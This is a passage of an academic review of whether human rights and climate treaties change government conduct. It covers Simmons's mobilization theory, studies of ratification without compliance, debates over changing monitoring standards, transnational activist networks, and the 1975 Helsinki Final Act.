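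Self-reporting can still produce damaging admissions. Gupta and van Deursen (2025), in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime*, examined a UN summary of reports that developed countries had filed under the system that preceded the Paris framework. The countries' own 2023 projections, based on policies then in place, showed that none was on track for its 2030 target. Together they projected that their emissions would rise by 0.5 per cent between 2020 and 2030, although the pandemic had made 2020 emissions unusually low.

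Developing countries tried to use these figures at UN climate meetings in Dubai, Bonn and Baku in 2023 and 2024. In Bonn, Brazil asked what further measures developed countries were taking, and others wanted the meeting to note the findings "with serious concern". Developed countries replied that the information was out of date, and later that singling out particular figures would be cherry-picking. Each meeting postponed the matter to the next.

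Gupta and van Deursen conclude that transparency did not lead to accountability in this case. But they only studied how the information was used within the UN talks, where the governments under criticism could block any agreed text. Those governments have no such veto when an opposition party or a newspaper quotes the same projections at home.

UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts registered for UN climate conferences. Seventy-seven per cent backed using the Paris framework to compare countries' efforts to cut emissions. Fifty-seven per cent expected naming and shaming, meaning public criticism of governments that break a norm or promise, to have a substantial effect on climate policy in their own country. Those who thought it most effective tended to come from democracies with good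 institutions, strong public concern about climate change and ambitious targets.

These are expectations rather than observations of what governments did, and people who have spent years in climate talks may want to believe the talks matter. Respondents also preferred criticism to come from scientists and neutral bodies such as the United Nations. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, says such organisations do not really do this, and that campaign groups and the media do it more effectively.

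A UC San Diego survey suggests that international visibility and domestic political pressure plausibly helped keep European governments to their climate goals when Russian gas supplies faltered after the invasion of Ukraine. The survey cannot separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the European Union's emissions laws, which member states had to follow anyway.

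## Treaty ratification and the mobilization of rights claimants

Reports and reviews help people who already know what they want from their government. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that ratifying a treaty can also change what people demand and improve their chances of getting it. In Dai's model, each domestic group has a settled interest, and whether it can defend that interest depends on its votes and information. Simmons also considers people who may not yet think they have a right at all, often in countries where voters cannot easily remove their leaders.

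### What ratification can change

Simmons describes three mechanisms: the national agenda, litigation and popular mobilization.

Most governments have little control over which treaties come up for negotiation, so a treaty can change a government's priorities even if its preferences stay the same. A government may dislike the use of child soldiers but never get round to changing its own recruitment rules. Once a treaty on the subject is open for ratification, the government's inaction starts to look like opposition. A treaty can also help legislators who all want reform but disagree about which bill to pass, because it gives them a single text to compare with existing law. Simmons expects these effects mainly in democracies that already sympathise with the treaty, and expects them to change statutes more than conduct.

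A treaty may give litigants a legal argument against a government that is reluctant to comply, but the courts need some independence and people need to know that they have a claim. In Israel, a small human rights group cited the torture convention when it challenged interrogators' use of "moderate physical pressure". The Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1999 but left parliament free to authorise it by statute. Legislators would have had to defend torture openly to do so, and the sociologist Stanley Cohen remarked that Israel would be the only country in the world to authorise torture by law.

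Scholars of the American civil rights movement disagree about how much court victories matter. Gerald Rosenberg argued that the movement was succeeding anyway, and that courts can do little against officials determined to resist them. Simmons sides with those who think even a losing lawsuit can help a movement, because lawsuits attract publicity and need only a few participants.

Mobilization involves many more people. A treaty may first lead them to value a right more. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied indigenous women in Hong Kong who had trouble claiming property. They made much more progress when they described this as a violation of their human rights, citing the UN convention on discrimination against women, than when others could dismiss it as a family quarrel.

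Ratification may also make a campaign more likely to succeed. Legislators who voted for a treaty find it awkward to call its contents unreasonable. Opposition politicians may take up the issue to embarrass the government, and exporters may back it to avoid friction with customers abroad, even if neither cares much about the right itself. Where courts are useless, campaigners can still hold officials to their own words, a tactic the political scientist Kevin O'Brien calls rightful resistance.

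### Value times probability of success

Simmons treats the incentive to mobilize as an expected value:

*E* = *V* × *p*,

where *V* is the value people place on winning a right and *p* is the probability that they will win it if they mobilize. In a harsh autocracy *V* is high, because people lack basic freedoms, but *p* is close to zero. In a stable democracy *p* is high, but people already have most of the rights in the treaty, so *V* is low.

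If a treaty raises the two quantities by Δ*V* and Δ*p*, the expected value of mobilizing rises by

*p*Δ*V* + *V*Δ*p* + Δ*V*Δ*p*.

Simmons expects treaties to change people's values most in autocracies and their chances of success most in democracies. But in an autocracy the large Δ*V* counts for little because *p* is so small, and in a democracy the larger Δ*p* counts for little because *V* is so small. Only in between are both *V* and *p* large enough for the treaty to make much difference. Some invented numbers show the pattern:

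| Type of country | *V* before and after | *p* before and after | *E* before and after | Increase in *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 10 → 14 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Partly democratic or transitional | 6 → 8 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 2.40 → 3.60 | 1.20 |
| Stable democracy | 1 → 1 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the time and danger of mobilizing are equivalent to a loss of 3, ratification leads people to mobilize only in the transitional country. This illustrates Simmons's main prediction that treaties on civil and political rights have their largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

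The prediction depends heavily on how unlikely protest is to succeed under an autocracy. If *p* were 0.3 there instead of 0.02, the treaty would raise *E* from 3 to 4.2, as large an increase as in the transitional country. The formula also doesn't explain why anyone joins a protest that would probably succeed or fail without them. Simmons acknowledges this free-rider problem and suggests group loyalty, moral commitment and the career rewards of leading a movement as reasons people join anyway, but concedes that human rights organisations will usually have too few resources.

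Women's rights may follow a different pattern. *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties* points out that democracies comply with many civil and political provisions by definition, so theories built on those provisions may not apply to other rights. A country can hold free elections for decades and still let employers pay women less. Simmons gives Japan as one example of a treaty effect, since women's groups there used the women's convention to lobby for stronger laws against employment discrimination. In the formula, *V* was still high for Japanese women even though Japan was a stable democracy.

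### Sincere and strategic ratifiers

Governments choose which treaties to join, so those that behave better after ratifying one might have improved anyway. Researchers call this the selection problem.

Simmons divides governments into three classes. Sincere ratifiers value what the treaty requires and expect to comply. False negatives support the treaty's aims but fail to ratify it, usually because of their domestic institutions. The United States, for example, has never ratified the women's convention, although its own laws protect women's rights fairly well. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the US states guard their powers, and independent courts might apply a treaty in ways the government didn't foresee.

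False positives, or strategic ratifiers, ratify treaties without much intention of complying. When Simmons wrote, Burundi, Uzbekistan and Cambodia had ratified all six human rights treaties she studied. Such governments avoid immediate criticism and may face pressure to comply only later, perhaps after they have left office. Simmons found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to ratify towards the end of their time in power. Strategic ratifiers can also misjudge the risk. Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention, which later Chilean governments used to hold him accountable.

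In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) described follow-up research with Richard Nielsen, which found that ratification brought almost none of the aid, trade or praise that many scholars assumed strategic ratifiers were after. Ratifying the torture convention or the main treaty on civil and political rights did not bring a detectable increase in foreign aid, trade or investment. The US State Department never mentioned other countries' ratifications in 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008. Governments may still have hoped for rewards that never came, but foreign inducements look like a poor explanation of why they ratified.

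Researchers can try to separate a treaty's effect from the effect of good intentions only because some well-meaning governments don't ratify (false negatives) and some governments without good intentions do (false positives). Simmons used the reasons for these mismatches as instruments, meaning factors that influence whether a country ratifies but, ideally, affect its human rights record only through ratification. Examples include a country's ratification procedure, its legal tradition and the number of its neighbours that have already ratified.

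The models also include country and year fixed effects. Country effects control for lasting differences between countries, such as Norway always having treated prisoners better than Uzbekistan has. Year effects control for changes that affect every country at once, such as those following a world conference on women.

Using neighbours' ratifications and legal traditions as instruments, along with country effects, is a serious attempt to solve the selection problem, but it probably doesn't remove it. A wave of democratization may lead a whole region to ratify a treaty and stop torturing people at the same time, which would make neighbours' ratifications a poor instrument. Legal traditions hardly ever change, so they cannot explain why a country ratified in 1990 and not in 1985. Country effects don't account for a new government that ratifies a treaty and also fires the worst police chiefs.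 Powell and Staton add in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* that a government may decide whether to ratify and whether to comply as a single choice, so researchers should model the two together.

### The tests on women's rights and torture

Simmons compared countries' records on women's rights before and after they joined the women's convention, using the ratio of girls to boys in elementary school, the ratio of women to men in public employment, and access to modern reproductive health care. She found that countries committed to the convention were more likely to improve on all three measures. The effects were much stronger in secular states than in those with an official religion, which fits the idea that people can use a treaty only where its message has some chance of acceptance.

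Gevrek and Guner (2024), in *International Organizations and Gender Parity in Education*, compared female with male enrolment in primary, secondary and tertiary education across 190 countries from 1980 to 2018. They found that ratification was associated with progress for women, which supports Simmons's result over a longer period. Some of their regressions included fixed effects, but these alone cannot rule out that governments ratified when they were already planning to educate more girls.

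Torture is a harder test because, as Simmons notes, many governments believe that they need harsh interrogation to maintain order and stay in office, whereas they lose little power by sending girls to school. Simmons measured how widespread torture was on a five-point scale that Hathaway had built from US State Department reports. Ratifying the torture convention made severe torture less likely in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, as the theory predicts.

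Simmons found no such improvement at the extremes. Among stable autocracies from 1985 to 1996, those that had ratified the convention scored about 0.4 of a point worse on average than those that had not. This simple comparison does not estimate the treaty's effect, but it helps explain why studies that pool all countries have often found that ratifiers behave no better than others, or even worse.

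Simmons describes the statistical results as correlations, not strictly proof of causation. The law professor Eric Posner objected that the tests covered only a handful of treaty provisions, and that governments may comply less with provisions that are hard to measure. The second objection is somewhat persuasive for torture, which takes place out of sight, but less so for school enrolment, which many governments would count with or without a treaty.

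In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), the political scientist Yonatan Lupu took a different approach to the selection problem, estimating governments' underlying willingness to make commitments from the many treaties they had or had not joined, much as researchers place legislators on a political scale from their votes. Comparing countries with similar preferences, Lupu found that the women's convention had improved women's rights, but that neither the torture convention nor the covenant on civil and political rights had a significant effect. This supports Simmons on women's rights and casts doubt on the torture convention's average effect. It doesn't directly contradict the claim that the torture convention helps in transitional countries, since a benefit there could disappear in the average.

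### Women's health care in Colombia

Colombia shows how mobilization and litigation can work together. The country ratified the women's convention in 1982. When it wrote a new constitution in 1991, women's groups appealed to the convention to demand a guarantee of basic health care for women. At the time, Colombia banned abortion in all circumstances.

In 2005 the lawyer Mónica Roa challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court, relying partly on international human rights law. The court ruled in 2006 that abortion must be legal when the pregnancy endangers the woman's life or health, and in some other cases such as rape. Campaigners had drawn on the convention to argue that women have a right to health care, and Simmons considers this argument crucial in the case.

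Twenty-four years passed between ratification and the ruling, so a study of what governments do in the first few years after ratifying would have missed this effect. The long delay also makes it harder to say how much the convention contributed, because by then the new constitution had given Colombians many other rights and a powerful court in which to claim them. Campaigners might have won on those grounds alone, though the convention had already helped them shape the constitution.

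Joel Trachtman based another objection to Simmons on this overlap between treaties and national law. He argued that a treaty is redundant if a government intends to improve its conduct and irrelevant if it does not. Simmons replied that redundancy is useful in a legal system because people who lose under one rule can try another. Simmons, Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg also found that countries that ratified the covenant on civil and political rights later wrote constitutions closer to its text. Treaties were associated with better conduct both directly and through these constitutions.

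### When mobilization provokes repression

Simmons's formula includes what claimants stand to gain from mobilizing, but governments often respond to protest with violence. Conrad and Ritter (2011), in *Tenure, Treaties, and Torture*, modelled this as a contest between a leader and a group with a demand. In their model, ratification encourages the group to mobilize, which gives the leader a reason to repress it, but also discourages repression because the leader is more likely to end up in court over it.

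Let *θ* be the leader's probability of staying in office without giving in to the group. Giving in divides this probability by *κ*, a number greater than 1, so that conceding costs the leader *S* = *θ* − *θ*/*κ*. Let *φ* be the probability that repression leads to costly litigation. If both sides choose their best response to each other, the level of repression without a treaty is

*r* = *S* / (1 + *φ*)².

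A treaty raises the litigation risk by a small amount *ε* and gives the group a small advantage *β* in winning its demand. Repression then becomes

*r* = *β* + *S* / (1 + *φ* + *ε*)².

The treaty thus adds *β* to repression but reduces the part that depends on *S*. Suppose *κ* is 2, *φ* is 0.2, *ε* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.015. For a secure leader with a 90 per cent chance of staying in office, the treaty reduces repression from about 0.31 to 0.28. For an insecure leader with a 20 per cent chance, it raises repression slightly, from about 0.069 to 0.074. With these numbers, the treaty reduces repression only if the leader's chance of staying in office is above about 29 per cent.

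In the model, secure leaders repress more to begin with because they have more to lose by conceding. This is in tension with Conrad and Ritter's argument that insecure leaders repress because protest frightens them most. But the model's prediction about the treaty's effect does not depend on which kind of leader starts out more repressive.

Conrad and Ritter tested it on the torture convention with a statistical model that also accounts for which governments choose to ratify. They found less torture after ratification under secure leaders and no effect under insecure ones. This complicates Simmons's prediction, because transitional countries often have insecure leaders. The people with the best combination of motive and opportunity to protest may therefore face a government with especially strong reasons to crush them. Both results could be right if the improvement in transitional countries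 comes mainly from those with secure leaders, but testing this would require separating countries by both regime and leaders' job security.

### Why the evidence is strongest for litigation

Of Simmons's three mechanisms, litigation has the best evidence because researchers have examined more of the steps between ratification and better conduct. Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink found that countries with specific treaty commitments had many more domestic human rights prosecutions. Earlier work by Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink had linked such prosecutions to improved human rights. Conrad and Ritter's results are also consistent with this, since in their model fear of courts restrains secure leaders. These studies don't fully solve the selection problem, because a government that lets prosecutors charge police officers may already have decided to stop torture.

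There is less direct evidence that ratification makes people mobilize. Simmons's results for transitional countries are consistent with this effect, but these countries may also improve because their courts are becoming more independent. Case studies of countries such as Colombia show campaigners using treaties, but not how hard they would have campaigned without them.

Simmons later looked for an effect on public opinion. In surveys between 2005 and 2011, Simmons asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit the abuse of detainees during interrogation, even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. A randomly chosen half also read that the torture convention prohibited such abuse and that their country had ratified it. Reading this increased the share answering "yes" from 56 to 67 per cent in the United States and from 37 to 50 per cent in Colombia.

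The respondents were mostly students, academics and people attending international relations conferences, who may care more about treaties than most people. The added sentence mentioned both the prohibition and the ratification, so the experiment cannot show which changed people's minds. Agreeing with a treaty in a survey is also much easier than joining a protest. In a later reassessment, *Mobilizing Civil Rights*, Simmons (2023) still maintains that rights improve where people have the motive and means to demand them, and notes that some of the most persistent scepticism comes from law scholars who distrust quantitative methods in general.

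The effect of the agenda mechanism is the hardest to separate from what governments already wanted, because the mechanism works only where governments sympathise with the treaty. Thania Sanchez found that ratifying the torture convention led many, but not all, Latin American countries to change their criminal codes. A treaty can therefore shape legislation, but a new article in the criminal code may do little for a prisoner if nobody enforces it.

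Courts have limits too. In another study from 2013, Lupu found that the covenant on civil and political rights improved freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion in countries with independent courts, but did not reduce torture or political killings. Lupu's explanation is that evidence of torture and killings is harder to obtain. A prisoner who alleges torture may have no witnesses except the guards, whereas a newspaper can show a judge the order that closed it down.

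## Ratification without compliance

By 1992 Guatemala had ratified all six of the main United Nations human rights treaties, yet abuses there reached extreme levels in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had joined five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) uses these cases to introduce decoupling, which means formally adopting a policy or treaty without changing practice.

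The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt procedures because other people regard them as proper, whether or not the procedures help with the work. For example, a company may publish an equal opportunities policy and go on hiring as before.

A government can also break a treaty because it lacks the capacity to comply. Its ministers may want the police to stop beating suspects but be unable to pay for training and inspectors. Or it may defy the rule openly by refusing to ratify the treaty, withdrawing from it or claiming a right to do what it forbids. Money and training may be enough to help a government that lacks capacity, while one that never ratified has made no promise that campaigners at home can quote. A government that decouples has publicly accepted a rule it could follow but doesn't, so campaigners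 can accuse it of hypocrisy.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to comply. Hathaway points out that police and officials get used to repressive methods and often keep their jobs when the government changes. Abuses may therefore continue under a new minister who sincerely wants to end them, much as they did under a cynical predecessor.

### Why repressive governments ratify

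A government that ratifies a treaty takes on a legal duty and also declares its position to others. Hathaway compares this declaration to "position taking" in the US Congress, where a member can please voters with a speech or a vote that changes nothing. Since other states seldom enforce human rights treaties, a government can take credit for its position without carrying out the policy. It may even face less pressure to reform, because foreign investors and aid donors can point to the ratification when their own shareholders or voters ask about abuses.

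The credit for ratifying may not be worth much, since Simmons and Nielsen found almost no extra aid, trade or praise afterward. But a government that expects no enforcement needs only a small or imagined reward to ratify. Governments also imitate each other. As more countries ratify a treaty, those that haven't start to look like deviants, so later governments may join with less conviction than earlier ones. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui add that many governments ratified during the Cold War, when they could expect a superpower to defend or ignore whatever they did at home.

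What a government risks by ratifying a treaty depends partly on who could enforce it domestically. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, argued that a poor human rights record should discourage ratification more in democracies than in dictatorships, because courts and voters in a democracy might hold the government to the treaty. Such a pattern would be indirect evidence for the domestic constituency model, since governments would be avoiding promises that people at home could use against them.

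In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) found little sign that repressive governments were wary of joining human rights treaties. They studied which of 182 states belonged to the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights from 1976 to 2003. Repressive governments were as likely to have joined at least one of the two as governments that respected these rights reasonably well. Among repressive governments, democracies were as likely to have joined as autocracies. By 2003 almost every government had joined at least one.

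### Hathaway's comparison of ratifiers and non-ratifiers

Hathaway's 2002 study covered nearly forty years and measured genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of men in parliament. Countries that had ratified the relevant worldwide treaty had better average records on all five, but often only slightly. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), parties to the torture convention averaged 2.70 and other countries 2.76.

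The gap was much wider for an optional clause of that convention, under which other governments can file complaints. Countries that had accepted the clause averaged 2.06, better than the 2.85 average for the rest. This would be expected if abusive governments readily join a treaty that has no consequences for them but avoid a clause that might expose them. Some regional treaties showed the reverse of the usual pattern. In the Organization of American States, countries that had ratified the regional torture convention averaged 3.26, worse than the 2.96 average for members that had not.

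Hathaway then controlled for other influences on human rights, including wealth, democracy, war and each country's score in the previous year. No treaty was reliably associated with better practice. Parties to the genocide convention had worse records than expected, and so did parties to the torture convention in some versions of the analysis. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on several measures, such as women's share of seats in parliament, but worse on torture.

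Hathaway did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with worse practices might have been more likely to ratify, which could produce the same result, and Hathaway had no instrument to correct for this selection problem. Monitors might also have known more about violations in countries that had ratified. Hathaway thought this was unlikely to explain the results, because the US State Department seemed to treat countries more leniently in its reports just after they ratified.

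### The paradox of empty promises

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's 2005 study of 153 states from 1976 to 1999 considered a government's treaties separately from its citizens' connections abroad. The researchers used State Department reports, and secondarily Amnesty International's, to place each country in one of five categories each year, according to how common political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and political murder were. The categories ranged from countries where these abuses were rare to those where terror reached the whole population.

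They counted how many of the six main treaties each government had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organisations its citizens belonged to. The number of organisations ranged from 0 to 3,127 and averaged about 495. Their statistical model also controlled for national income, trade, democracy, population and earlier repression.

Governments that had ratified more treaties were more repressive than otherwise similar governments, while those whose citizens belonged to more international organisations were less repressive. The table shows the model's predicted chances that an otherwise average autocracy would fall into the middle category, in which political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common.

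| Citizens' links to international organisations | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 46% |
| Average | 28% | 42% |
| Strong | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the paradox of empty promises. Governments ratify treaties for appearances, but this helps make human rights a standard that few can openly reject, and campaigners then use that standard against them. The researchers also propose a worse possibility, radical decoupling, in which ratification shields a government from criticism and lets it become more violent.

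The evidence for radical decoupling is weak. Governments ratified more treaties over time, so anything that worsened scores everywhere over the same period could look like an effect of ratification. When the researchers added year effects, the association with treaties was still negative but no longer statistically significant, while the association with citizens' links remained. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop governments that were already becoming more repressive.

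The result on citizens' links supports the domestic constituency model, because it suggests that people with outside contacts can restrain a government that no other state will punish. But the model is limited by the result on treaties, since ratification seems to achieve little where nobody can use the treaty.

Yet the study does not show that citizens succeeded by quoting their government's promises. In the table, strong links lower the risk by 8 percentage points in a country that has ratified none of the six treaties and by 9 points in a country that has ratified all of them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected links to help whether or not a government had ratified. Repression may also explain part of the association, since a repressive government can stop its citizens from joining organisations abroad.

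### The worst abusers

The 2007 study came closer to testing whether domestic groups make a treaty more effective. Among all states, joining the covenant on civil and political rights was associated with less repression in those that were more democratic or had more nongovernmental organisations. There was no such pattern for the torture convention.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui then looked only at governments that were already repressive when they ratified, meaning that political imprisonment was at least extensive. Neither treaty had a detectable effect on them one year later. To allow for the time it takes to train police or change officials' minds, the researchers repeated the test for every interval up to 15 years and still found no effect. Governments in the most violent category had roughly a 50 per cent chance of improving at all, whether or not they had ratified.

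Democracy did not make the treaties effective among these governments. Nongovernmental organisations may have helped slightly under the covenant, but that result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that the treaties may have kept some governments from becoming even worse. Still, the study does not support the hope that the most repressive governments will eventually keep their promises.

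### Have monitors become stricter?

All of these studies rely on scores that researchers derive from human rights reports. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that the reports' standard of accountability became stricter over the years, as monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse. A government could therefore treat its prisoners better and still receive the same score.

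Suppose *θ* is a government's actual respect for rights and *τ* is the standard that monitors apply. The government gets a bad score whenever *θ* is below *τ*. If *θ* rises from 2 to 3 while *τ* rises from 2.5 to 3.5, the score is bad both times and the data don't show the improvement. If the government ratified a treaty in between, the treaty appears to have done nothing. If *τ* had risen from 1.5 to 3.5 instead, the score would have gone from good to bad, and the treaty could appear to have done harm.

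The scores show only whether *θ* is above or below *τ*, so they cannot show which of the two has moved. Fariss therefore added records of mass killings and executions, which researchers can revise as evidence emerges. In the statistical model, Fariss assumes that the standard for these records stayed the same but lets the standard for the annual reports change from year to year. If mass killings become rarer while report scores stay flat, the model's estimates imply that monitors have become stricter.

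The corrected data show that respect for human rights improved over the period and that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better conduct instead of worse. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, extended the result to other UN human rights treaties and found that it held under various measures and models. The result is still an association, and a better measure of repression does not solve the selection problem.

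Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had considered a related possibility in 2005, that ratification itself attracts closer scrutiny. For a random sample of 15 countries, 14 of which had ratified the torture convention, they compared the State Department's reporting on torture before and after ratification. They concluded that the reports had not changed systematically, but their figures seem to support Fariss more than that conclusion suggests. In 11 of the 14 countries, the passage on torture was longer three years after ratification than three years before, and the average length rose from about 256 to 551 words. The passage grew in all eight countries whose repression score was the same at both dates. Monitors were evidently recording more, although longer reports do not necessarily lead to harsher scores.

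David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov criticized Fariss's correction because they doubted that the standard had changed and that mass killings belong on the same scale as more common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They replaced the data on these lesser abuses with random numbers and still got the same upward trend, which suggests that the data on rare mass killings produced it. When they weighted the indicators more equally, the improvement disappeared. Fariss rejected both objections in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019).

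The second objection seems more serious. A government can stop massacring villagers but keep torturing suspects, or switch from massacres to torture because torture attracts less attention. If so, a fall in mass killings is weak evidence of how police treat suspects.

Later research has examined the reports themselves. Park, Greene and Michael Colaresi used text analysis to study how new information technology had changed the reports, and found that their writers had come to distinguish between more kinds of rights. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023) asked whether bias came from the people who write the reports or from the academics who score them. They found evidence of changing standards in the reports but not among the academics. This supports Fariss's premise that monitoring has changed, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be or that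 mass killings are the right yardstick for it.

The claim that treaties make governments more repressive therefore looks doubtful, since the association weakens with year effects and reverses with Fariss's correction. The evidence that governments ratify treaties without complying is much harder to dismiss. Even if monitors became stricter over time, they would still have judged all countries in a given year by roughly the same standard, and in same-year comparisons repressive governments ratified about as readily as others. Hathaway lists Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties to the torture convention with well-documented records of horrific abuse.

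### When an empty promise gains force

A change of government can make an old treaty commitment easier to enforce. When Hathaway examined countries whose fair trial scores had changed by two points or more on a four-point scale, the most common visible reason was a change of government, usually from democracy to dictatorship or the reverse. A treaty that a dictator ratified for show still binds the next government, and judges or prosecutors who were powerless before may then be able to apply it, as happened with Pinochet's ratification of the torture convention.

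A promise can also gain force without a change of rulers if people at home can organise around it and reach allies abroad. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc did this with the Helsinki accords of 1975. Such campaigns are more likely to succeed when they can document breaches and the government cares what outsiders think of it.

Leaders who owe their power and wealth to repression are unlikely to keep a promise to end it, because doing so could hurt them far more than embarrassment abroad. Even a formal right to complain may then make little difference. Under an optional protocol to the covenant on civil and political rights, victims can complain to a UN committee once they have exhausted domestic remedies. More than half of the states that accepted this procedure were repressive, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that accepting it made them no more likely to reform. Victims may be too frightened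 to complain, and the government can ignore the committee if they do.

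## Foreign allies of domestic groups, and the Helsinki monitoring groups

Some campaigners have no court, newspaper or parliament at home that will take up their complaint. In Dai's terms they have no electoral leverage, and in Simmons's formula their chance of success is close to zero. They can sometimes raise that chance by finding allies abroad, because even a dictator may need another country's loans, grain or technology. The most famous attempt began in Moscow in 1976, when eleven people set out to monitor whether the Soviet Union was keeping the promises it had made at Helsinki the year before.

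### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this route in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) and named it the boomerang pattern. It starts when a government blocks local activists who want to change its conduct. The activists send information to organisations abroad, which persuade their own governments, or an international body, to press the first government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* sums up the route as local, then international, then local again.

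The early cases came mostly from Latin America. *Seeing Double* (Hafner-Burton and Ron 2009) describes how activists in countries such as Argentina and Uruguay got evidence of abuses past their governments to allies in the North. These allies prodded journalists to investigate and eventually shamed Northern governments into changing their policies. In 1978, for example, Argentina's military rulers agreed to admit human rights inspectors from the Organization of American States, and the United States released export credits it had withheld. The boomerang worked best when part of the US government was already willing to listen.

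Keck and Sikkink distinguished four methods that activist networks, which have no armies and little money, use to gain influence. Information politics means getting reliable facts quickly to people who can use them. A list of prisoners with names, dates and charges is more useful to a foreign legislator than a general complaint about tyranny. In symbolic politics, activists use a person or event to make a distant problem vivid, as the mothers of Argentina's disappeared did by marching in white headscarves. In leverage politics, they bring in someone stronger, who can threaten to withhold aid or trade, or embarrass the government in front of others. Accountability politics means quoting a government's own promises back to it.

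Only accountability politics requires the government to have made a commitment. Activists can publicise torture, and the US Congress can cut aid because of it, whether or not the government responsible has signed any agreement. The success of a boomerang therefore doesn't prove that a commitment had an effect. Proving that requires evidence that the commitment gave activists or their allies something they would otherwise have lacked.

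### The spiral model

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink made the boomerang part of a longer account of how countries move from abuse to compliance. Risse and Ropp later restated the account's five phases in *Introduction and overview*.

In the first phase, repression, so little information leaves the country that the government has nothing to deny. This phase can last a long time. Once foreign groups have enough evidence to start lobbying, the government enters the second phase, denial, and rejects their right to judge its internal affairs. But even this denial draws it into an argument about human rights. In the third phase, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners or signing a treaty, to quiet its critics. It expects these to do it little harm, but they encourage its opponents at home to organise.

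The fourth phase is prescriptive status, in which the government accepts the norms as valid, ratifies treaties, changes its laws and sets up bodies to hear complaints. In the fifth, rule-consistent behaviour, it actually keeps to the norms over a long period. Across the phases, officials first calculate what they must give up, then find themselves arguing on their critics' terms, and finally comply out of habit.

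Risse and his colleagues compared successes from the 1980s, including Chile, South Africa, Poland and Czechoslovakia, with harder cases such as Guatemala, Kenya and Indonesia. They concluded that the phases applied across regions and types of regime, and that countries passed through them faster and faster between the 1960s and the 1990s.

The third phase makes the model hard to refute, because the model fits whether a government facing growing protest concedes more or cracks down without restraint. A country that has not reached the fifth phase may also just need more time. Risse and Ropp acknowledge that they did not specify well enough when commitment leads to compliance. They had also assumed that governments control their own territory, and that a core of democracies respected human rights and could credibly press others to do so. American treatment of detainees after 2001 weakened the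 second assumption.

Hafner-Burton and Ron raise a broader doubt about this research. Scholars who use case studies tend to be more hopeful about human rights pressure than those who use statistics, partly because researchers who want to show that norms matter tend to study places where norms seem to have had an effect. Early work concentrated on Latin America, where local activists had strong allies in American churches and in Congress. Even studies of countries that got little attention from Washington tended to look for some connection with US policy. The Soviet bloc is a harder test, since no foreign government could simply cut off aid to a superpower.

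### The bargain at Helsinki

In August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) in Helsinki. The states included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. Soviet leaders had sought such a conference for two decades because they wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and with them Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe.

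They got much of this. The signatories declared one another's frontiers inviolable and promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. West Germany, which still hoped for reunification, secured a sentence that allowed states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement. The United States went on refusing to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

In return, Western governments insisted on human rights. Under Principle VII, one of ten in the Final Act, states promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief. A separate agenda item, or "basket", covered human contacts, information and culture. A US briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library calls this the "freer movement" issue. Under this basket, governments promised to look favourably on requests to visit relatives, join family members abroad or marry a foreigner,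 and not to expel journalists for doing their jobs.

Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in a memoir that several members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had worried about these provisions. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house. This was a reasonable expectation because the Final Act was non-binding. Its signatories stated that it could not be registered under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which covers treaties. The clause on non-intervention also gave governments a ready answer to criticism.

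Two procedural provisions proved very important because they gave Soviet citizens the wording of the promise and a date on which other governments would ask about it. Each government had to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The signatories also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out. In addition, Principle VII confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights".

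### Monitoring from a Moscow apartment

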